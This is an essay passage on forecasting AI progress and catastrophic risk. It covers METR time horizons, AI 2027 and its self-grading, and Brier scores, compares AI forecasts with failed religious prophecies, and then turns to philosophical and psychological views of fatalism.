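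This is a good answer to anyone who compares AI risk in general with the mugger, but it doesn't work for everyone. Some people in the 2022 tournament put the probability at one in a million or less, and a person who sincerely holds that view can reasonably worry more about other dangers. Hinton and others say 10%, but nobody has shown that 10% is right, and a mugger doesn't become more credible by saying that his threat has a 10% chance of being true. The AI estimates are more credible than his because people can examine the reasons behind them, such as Carlsmith's steps and the July incident.

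The comparison with the mugger also becomes fairer when somebody asks for money or a law, because the case then depends on how much the proposed action would reduce the risk, and that reduction can be tiny even if the risk is large. A treaty that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% would prevent 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, and could justify very large costs. A donation that cut it by one part in a trillion would prevent less than a hundredth of an expected death, and its supporters could make it look important only by counting trillions of people who might live in the future. A fatalist believes the reduction is always zero, so even a 95% chance of catastrophe gives them no reason to pay for preventing it.

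## Dated forecasts, and what happens when the date passes

Some AI forecasts give dates, so people can check them against what happens, which they can't do with a 10% chance of extinction. Most of these dated forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive, which is only one factor in the formula for catastrophic risk. Preachers have also set dates for the end of the world, and psychologists have studied how believers respond when the prediction fails. Like those believers, an AI forecaster who gets a date wrong can either admit the mistake or explain it away.

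### How a trend becomes a date

Many forecasters start from the trend in AI models' "time horizons", which METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of this kind to the results:

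P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. An AI agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 has a horizon of less than 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend line begins. It is 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months.

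Suppose that a model released in April 2026 had a horizon of exactly 16 hours, and someone wants to know when AI will manage a month of work, which is about 167 hours. The horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 times

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | February 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | February 2028 |

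The choice of doubling time moves the date by a year. The 89-day figure describes recent progress better, but it is based on fewer models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the fast rate will probably slow down in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but that growth must slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

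The starting point is also uncertain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and used estimates for the rest. The best models also fail at few of the tasks, which leaves little evidence about where their success rate falls to 50%. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95% range ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a gap of about two doublings, or six months of progress at the fastest rate.

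The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The two doubling times come from slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also differ a little in difficulty from the old ones.

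### What the date leaves out

A system that fails half the time isn't much use for a month-long project that nobody checks. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Reaching 167 hours would take about 5.7 doublings, or 17 months at 89 days each, instead of 10 months. Even then, an 80% success rate is far below what most employers expect.

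Running a model again doesn't always help, because it often fails at the same tasks each time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, since someone who knows a company's code can often do the same job faster. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, so an AI that could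 do a month of programming in 2027 wouldn't necessarily be able to do a month of legal or managerial work.

The date also implies nothing about harm. METR's curve would look the same whether or not a model that can work for a month follows instructions faithfully. In Carlsmith's argument, the trend bears mainly on the first of his six steps.

### Arrival forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts a milestone it calls the "automated coder". This is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

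To predict the arrival of an automated coder from METR's trend, a forecaster has to guess which time horizon would be enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his guess for the 80% horizon from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. In its August update, AI Futures Project concedes that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

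The August update therefore adds two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles coding speed, that an automated coder would multiply it by 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19:

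log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. If uplift today is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. If it is 4, as a survey of Anthropic's employees suggested, the wait is 13 months. Nobody has measured today's uplift well enough to choose among these.

All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters say that, with one exception, they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

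The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a different question in April and May. It defined "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

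| Forecaster | What arrives | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Panel's superforecasters | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Panel's experts | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

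Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions, since a company could automate its programmers decades before AI outperformed nearly every lawyer, manager and teacher. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives at all. The experts' median estimates were an 80% chance that it does and, if so, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Combined, these give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% closer to 2057.

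They also disagree about trends, as the row on eight-hour tasks shows. Even at the slowest of the three doubling times, task length would grow from Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours in about nine months. An expert who forecasts 2030 must expect progress to slow sharply or distrust METR's measurements, unless they hadn't seen this result. Many may not have, because METR published it three days before the survey closed.

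Since August, AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. It had not been clear about this before, and some of its forecasters had assumed something different from what its documentation implied. The condition is already slightly false, because Anthropic delayed a training run this year and OpenAI stopped several. If Congress passed the waiting period that Amodei wants, mid-2028 could pass without an automated coder, and Kokotajlo's forecast would be neither right nor wrong because its condition had not been met.

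### How to score a forecast

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event fails to occur, somebody who gave it 99% scores 0.98, and somebody who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Always saying 50% earns 0.25.

*2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. Because he gave a number, readers can tell that he was mistaken but not wildly so. Elon Musk claimed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human within a year. The same page grades this claim as mostly false, but it was hard to grade because AI was already far better than people at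 some things and worse at others.

Sceptics can score as badly as prophets. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. One question can't show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times, so forecasters should be judged on their average score over many questions.

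The formula also removes the temptation to exaggerate. Suppose that an event really has a 60% chance. Somebody who says 60% can expect an average score of

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

while somebody who says 99% can expect 0.39. A preacher or a chief executive may gain attention by sounding certain, but loses points.

A median date is harder to score than a probability. It means only that the forecaster sees an even chance of the event happening by then, so if mid-2028 passes without an automated coder, Kokotajlo gets a Brier score of 0.25, as any 50% forecast would. Scoring him properly requires his probabilities for several dates. Brendan Halstead, another AI Futures Project forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If both dates pass without one, he scores 0.36 for the first forecast and 0.64 for the second.

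### How "AI 2027" did

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate coding in early 2027 and build superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland described themselves as "highly uncertain" when *AI 2027* came out. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They chose to be specific even though each added detail made the whole story less likely. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. So the scenario wasn't a shared prediction that everything would happen in 2027, although its title made it sound like one.

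In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it calculated the pace of real progress compared with the story. If a score rises by ten points in six months in the story, but the same rise actually takes a year, the pace is 50%. The combined pace was about 65%. The table gives some individual results, including one from the August update.

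| "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best model scored 74.5% |
| The leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The gap was 0 to 2 months |
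| In mid-2026 China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first | The forecasters saw no sign of it |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", which covered the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write "AI 2027" and isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda, which never came.

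### Too slow as well as too fast

A well-known 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra turned out to be much too slow. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power transformative AI might need, and from that estimated when it would arrive. According to Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 3.7-fold one.

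Her figure came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. She had said this was the part of her estimate she was least sure of, so readers knew where to look for the mistake.

Forecasters can overestimate one kind of progress and underestimate another. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overestimating test scores gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their minds. However, the people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict the highest scores, so they have more reason to reconsider than the others.

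In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Mythos Preview achieved most of the predicted increase before the survey closed.

Some of these forecasts expected AI too soon and others too late, whereas a group biased towards doom would always expect it too soon. That doesn't make the forecasts accurate, but it distinguishes them from the long record of failed doomsday predictions, in which the predicted event never came.

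### William Miller's arithmetic

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from Daniel 8:14, which says the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Like many interpreters of his time, he took each day to mean a year. He counted from 457 BC, when the Persian king Artaxerxes allowed Jews to return to Jerusalem. Since there was no year zero, 2,300 years from then is 1844.

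Miller first expected Christ to return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that period ended, his follower Samuel Snow worked out a more exact date, 22 October 1844, and Miller accepted it shortly before the day came. By then tens of thousands of people were waiting for Christ, and some had left their crops in the fields. Christ did not appear, and Adventists still call this the Great Disappointment.

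Miller admitted he had been wrong about the date but still expected Christ to return soon. Many of his followers left the movement. A small group decided that Miller had the right date but had mistaken the event, and that on 22 October Christ had entered the inner part of a sanctuary in heaven. This group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

Miller's addition was correct, but he had no way to test his assumptions that a day meant a year and that the count began in 457 BC. METR's inputs are rough, but anyone with the money can check them by timing another programmer or running another model. The two methods are most alike when the AI forecaster chooses which time horizon counts as an automated coder, because nobody can test that choice until the milestone arrives.

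### "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known study of a failed prophecy concerns Dorothy Martin, a housewife from a Chicago suburb. In 1954 she announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group under false pretences, along with several paid observers, and described what they saw in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

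No saucers came, and early on 21 December Martin wrote down a new message in which God called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, people who had avoided reporters began telephoning them, and most of the committed members believed more firmly. In 1957 Festinger set out his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can ease the discomfort by keeping the belief and winning converts, whose agreement makes it seem more likely to be true.

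Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025). He uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers, which include the observers' notes, to argue that the group was seeking converts long before December, that the psychologists helped produce what they reported, and that the belief soon died out.

The evidence on the first point is good. The book claims that no publication printed a letter about the flood from Charles Laughead, a doctor who was one of Martin's main followers, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a UFO magazine. The psychologists' notes also describe members working hard to convert five visiting boys a few days before the date. The group did start calling the press after the date passed, but its members already wanted an audience and had changed how they sought one.

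The notes about Riecken are more damaging. The group believed that "Brother Henry" had a high spiritual rank, and he played along. On the night the prophecy failed, he walked out of the house and told Laughead that he was losing his faith. Laughead answered with a speech that included the line "I can't afford to doubt", which the psychologists took as support for their theory. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. A study in which the researcher prompts the reaction he is looking for can't show how believers react on their own.

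Kelly's account of the aftermath is less complete. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her group broke up, and she didn't defend the prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. But Kelly concedes that members kept believing for some days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space. Kelly counts only belief in this particular flood as surviving belief, and that didn't last long. His evidence doesn't quite support his statement that every major claim in the book is false.

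Other studies support him on the main point. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through failed predictions found that neither responded by seeking converts, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced either their efforts to convert people or the success of those efforts. Melton, however, argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples fell apart immediately, and that scholars mostly study the groups that survive because the others leave little behind. The Adventists, for example, are easier to study today than the many Millerites who left the movement in 1844.

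### Revision or rescue

AI forecasters also reinterpret their missed forecasts. A reinterpretation can make a forecast more accurate, or it can only protect it. Readers can tell which more easily when forecasters fix their definitions before the date, publish a score, and give a reason for each change.

| | Definition fixed beforehand | Published score | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's movement | Yes, Christ's visible return on a named day | Miller admitted the error | Some followers moved the event to heaven, where nobody could check it |
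| Martin's group | Yes, a flood on a named day | None | A message that only Martin received |
| "AI 2027" | For the numbers, yes | Yes, by its own authors | Mostly given, with a public spreadsheet |

"AI 2027" does much better than the religious cases, but some of the forecasters' choices are open to question. Their published graph of METR's time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, and at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected line from the same model. The forecasters reported both figures, so readers can hold them to the lower one. I think 66% is the fairer measure of what the group told the public, because readers in April 2025 saw only the faulty graph.

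The overall pace rose from 65% in the first grading to between 70% and 90% in August. Faster progress may explain part of the rise, but the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which it had done badly. The group discloses this, and there are reasons to give recent data more weight, but leaving out poor early results usually raises an average. The group also wonders whether it chose the wrong survey for its worst miss, a prediction about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It may have, but the miss should still count because the group picked the survey itself.

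Some of the group's choices went against its own interest. In the first grading, it could have averaged all 15 numerical predictions and announced a pace of 75% or even 84%. It chose a lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which it considered less important. Unlike a prophet whose date has passed, who can only postpone, the group has also moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in the spring of 2026, giving reasons each time.

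The weakest part of the method is its use of pace. If events fall short of the forecast, the group can conclude that the scenario is right but unfolding slowly, and it could keep concluding this for a very long time. The method includes checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it has no threshold for deciding that they are. A forecaster could fix this by naming a pace, such as 30% of the predicted rate, below which the scenario counts as wrong rather than late.

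Nobody could check Martin's claim that her group's goodness had prevented the flood. If people restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warnings will similarly say that the warnings worked. They may be right, as the scientists who warned about the ozone layer were. To make the claim believable, they would have to say beforehand which measures they think would prevent the disaster. Others could then check whether governments had taken those measures and whether the danger fell as a result.

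Sceptics need the same discipline. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) argues that "AI 2027" is far off the mark. Its author put his own forecast in writing because he felt he couldn't gloat later otherwise. He expects that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". People would disagree about whether 700 AI agents breaking into a company is particularly scary, so even an honest forecaster could argue that the first prediction had held.

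One version of the original "AI 2027" model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours in April, so the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks to get there. That looks very unlikely, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so the forecasters will have to decide how to grade the prediction.

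## What people do when they believe the end is certain

Some of William Miller's followers left their crops in the fields in 1844 because they didn't expect to need them. Other movements that expected the world to end have started political revolutions, according to Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026). Certainty about the end evidently leads people to act in very different ways. Philosophers have long argued about whether it is a reason to give up, and psychologists have begun to measure which beliefs about the end are associated with wanting to act.

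### The idle argument

The classic argument for doing nothing survives in Cicero's *de Fato* ("On Fate"), which the Roman statesman wrote in 44 BC. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument. It concerns a sick person:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
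3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

If fate makes it pointless to call a doctor, it makes a treaty on AI just as pointless. Cicero points out that anyone who followed this argument would do nothing all their life.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, rejected the argument although he believed in fate. Aulus Gellius reports in *Noctes Atticae* that Chrysippus defined fate as an eternal and unalterable chain of events but still held that people control their own decisions.

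In Cicero's account, Chrysippus replies that some fated outcomes depend on other events and some don't. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at the Olympic Games whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", meaning fated together. A sick person may likewise be fated both to call the doctor and to recover, in which case the first premise is false.

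Even if an outcome is settled, it doesn't follow that it would be the same whatever anyone did. If a patient is certain to call a doctor who will cure her, and she would die without treatment, then her recovery is certain but still depends on the doctor. The same can be true of bad outcomes. A man may be sure of an AI catastrophe only because he is sure that governments won't adopt a ban that would prevent it.

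Cicero also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention fate. If it has always been true that you will recover, you will recover with or without a doctor. He answers that a statement about the future can be true without anything forcing the event to happen. It was always true that the Roman general Scipio would capture the city of Numantia, but Scipio still had to capture it.

Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, thought that Chrysippus had conceded too much. He argued that if everything has earlier causes in an unbroken chain, nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, he said, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had defended his view against this kind of objection by comparing people to a cylinder. A push sets the cylinder moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, outside events prompt people to act, but their own character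 determines how they respond. Cicero suggests that the two sides may differ only in their terms. Scholars still disagree about how strong the Stoic position is. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that many objections by Alexander, a later critic of the Stoics, are unconvincing, but that his version of the idle argument succeeds.

The sick person doesn't need to decide whether her will is free before finding out whether people with her illness do better with treatment. Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that the treatment will work, since some diseases have no cure. But it does mean that anyone who wants to give up needs evidence that nothing helps, not just certainty about the outcome.

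### Prophets who hope to be wrong

In the Bible, God sends the prophet Jonah to announce the destruction of the great Assyrian city of Nineveh. Jonah runs away to sea, but obeys after three days inside a large fish. He tells the people that their city will be destroyed in forty days, and mentions no way to prevent it. They fast and dress in sackcloth, and God spares them. Jonah is furious. He tells God that he ran away because he knew God was merciful and might change his mind.

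The king of Nineveh hears an unconditional prophecy but treats it as conditional and fasts, because nobody knows whether God might relent. If he had accepted the idle argument, he would have seen no point in fasting.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy named a paradox after Jonah and the twentieth-century German philosopher Hans Jonas. In a passage quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, Dupuy explains that a prophet of doom has to describe the catastrophe as unavoidable, but does so to prevent it. If the prophet succeeds, the prophecy is false.

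Dupuy's 2005 paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* explains that Jonas began with the problem that people have a duty to foresee the consequences of modern technology because it is so powerful, but can't because it is so complex. Part of Jonas's answer, in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, was a "heuristics of fear". People often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it, so he asked them to imagine distant disasters on purpose. When humanity's survival is at stake, he wanted them to give a bad forecast more weight than a good one.

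This rule is useful when one option risks extinction and the others risk much less. It helps less when people can describe a terrible outcome for every option, for example when they warn that a pause in AI development would leave superintelligence to a dictator.

Jonas also defended prophets of doom whose predictions fail. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) quotes his view that people prophesy disaster to prevent it. Jonas therefore thought it would be very unjust to mock them when the worst doesn't happen, since their warning may have helped prevent it. Dupuy complains that the "collapsologists", French writers who expect industrial civilisation to collapse, agree with Jonas but quote him incompletely.

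Jonas is right that nobody should lose credit for preventing a disaster. His word "may" is important, though, because no disaster follows a groundless warning either. The people of Nineveh could not find out what would have happened if they had ignored Jonah.

### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy proposes that people treat the catastrophe as certain, an idea he calls "enlightened doomsaying". He applies it to climate change, nuclear weapons and dangerous technologies in general, not to AI in particular.

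Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that people fail to prevent catastrophes because they don't believe what they know. Before August 1914, the philosopher Henri Bergson felt that a war between France and Germany was both probable and impossible. When it came, he was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy says that governments likewise wait for a disaster to happen before they take it seriously. If they do prevent one, it seems never to have been possible, and the effort looks wasted. He rejects the precautionary principle, under which governments should not let scientific uncertainty delay measures against grave and irreversible damage, because he thinks uncertainty was never the main obstacle.

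People usually picture the future as a tree, where a warning describes a branch that leads to catastrophe and people can take another. Dupuy calls this "occurring time". In his alternative, "projected time", there is only one future and it is fixed. That future and people's expectations of it form a loop, because expectations affect what people do, and what they do produces the future.

A forecast in projected time has to remain true after people have reacted to it. If f(x) is what happens when people expect x, the forecast has to satisfy

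x = f(x)

Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point. Dupuy's example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners drew up a picture of the future that was optimistic enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on, and their actions were meant to make it come true. A catastrophe that people can prevent works differently:

| What people expect | What they do | What happens |
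|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | They act | No catastrophe |
| No catastrophe | They do nothing | A catastrophe |

Both forecasts turn out false, so there is no fixed point. Dupuy solves this by adding the words "barring an accident". The prophet announces a catastrophe that people will prevent, except for a small probability ε that they fail. This chance keeps the catastrophe in the future, and the threat of it makes people act, so they prevent it with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, nothing in the future would frighten anyone into acting. Dupuy insists that both outcomes belong to one partly undetermined future rather than to separate branches, and he compares them to superposed states in quantum mechanics.

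An ordinary probability forecast also escapes the paradox. Suppose that the risk is 80% if nobody expects a catastrophe, and that it falls steadily to 20% as people become certain of one:

f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people respond to a forecast by reducing the danger, so that the real risk equals 0.8 minus 0.6 times the announced risk. A forecaster who announces a 90% risk will be wrong, because the real risk will fall to 26%, while one who announces 50% will be right, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Finding the accurate forecast this way requires no new theory of time.

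Dupuy would object that a 50% forecast leaves people too calm. He sees the calm calculations of risk managers as proof of how easily people resign themselves to the intolerable. According to *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a 2025 review of his book in English translation, he also thinks talk of prevention and risk management mainly serves the people who produce it. Calculation can make a horrible outcome sound routine, but it can also justify drastic action, since even a small chance of extinction means millions of expected deaths.

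Dupuy's own proposal has a similar weakness. If people know that ε is small, they know that the catastrophe is unlikely, and that was the belief that was supposed to make them complacent. If they don't know, the prophet is misleading them. Some listeners may also conclude that if the future is fixed, there is no point in acting. Dupuy could answer, as Chrysippus did, that the future is fixed partly through what people do. But he admits that his ideas are difficult, and a short public warning would leave out most of the explanation.

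Dupuy himself cites the evidence most awkward for his argument. An English researcher found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If that is true, people are more likely to believe a prophet who brings a remedy than one who tells them the end is unavoidable.

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy warns against the opposite of fatalism. People who come to believe that saving the world depends on them may become more arrogant, and he thinks arrogance helped create the danger. This is close to what Hughes calls the messianic error.

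### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on the LessWrong forum and presented it as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or survive, and that people should help it die with more dignity. He was coy about how much of the post was an April Fools' joke, but the argument is serious.

By "dignity" he means something quite technical. An action earns dignity by improving humanity's odds of survival, measured on a logarithmic scale. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and

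dignity gained = log₂(odds after / odds before)

An action that doubles the odds therefore earns one unit, or "bit", however low the odds were to begin with.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Dignity gained | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 bit | 8,000 |
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1.3 billion |

The scale mainly helps morale. People who think humanity has a one in a million chance of survival will see that figure stay close to zero whatever they achieve, but they can still hope to double it. The scale doesn't change their priorities much, because the actions that raise the chance of survival most also earn the most dignity.

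For Yudkowsky, people die with dignity by improving humanity's odds of survival, so accepting death and giving up the fight doesn't count. On a strict fatalist's view, no one can earn any dignity in this sense, because nothing anyone does would change the odds.

Yudkowsky also expects that some readers will become desperate. A person who thinks every ordinary plan will fail may rely entirely on an unlikely assumption, or decide that the emergency excuses unethical behaviour. He argues that such plans usually make things worse, and so lose dignity. His advice against them is sensible, though it rests on his judgement of how people behave under pressure rather than on data.

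His advice is to keep trying to prevent catastrophe even if success is very unlikely, although his title suggests giving up. His later campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence fits that advice.

### Americans who expect the end

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied how beliefs about the end of the world relate to attitudes towards real dangers (*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

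Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026) reports that 28.9% of people in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so this isn't an exact national figure. But StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that between 29% and 39% of Americans in national polls believe they are living in the end times. People also mean different things by "the end". In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, or the physical destruction of the Earth.

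The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five types of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of America's GDP, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

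The questionnaire measured five dimensions of belief:

| Dimension | Question | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | Seeing risks as more severe, more support for extreme action |
| Human cause | Will people bring it about? | Seeing risks as more severe |
| Divine cause | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | Less support for extreme action |
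| Personal control | How much influence do I have over it? | More support for extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Will it be a good thing in the end? | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |

*Apocalypse now?*, a summary from Billet's university, UC Irvine, adds that people who blamed humans for the coming end also supported more extreme action. Petrova links this belief only to how severe people thought the risks were.

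In this survey, people who expected the end soon wanted to do more, and so did people with a greater sense of personal control. This contradicts the idea that people who expect the end soon stop caring about the future. It also fits the difference between pessimism and fatalism, because a belief about what is coming and when is separate from a belief about whether action makes a difference.

The match isn't exact, because someone who believes that God will end the world may still think people can affect when or how. The people of Nineveh expected God to destroy their city, and they repented at once. A modern believer who responded to AI by praying and repenting would look inactive in this survey, which asked only about budgets, soldiers and revolution. StudyFinds also reports that the five dimensions were distinct from fatalism as a general trait, so a low score for personal control doesn't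 mean a person is a fatalist.

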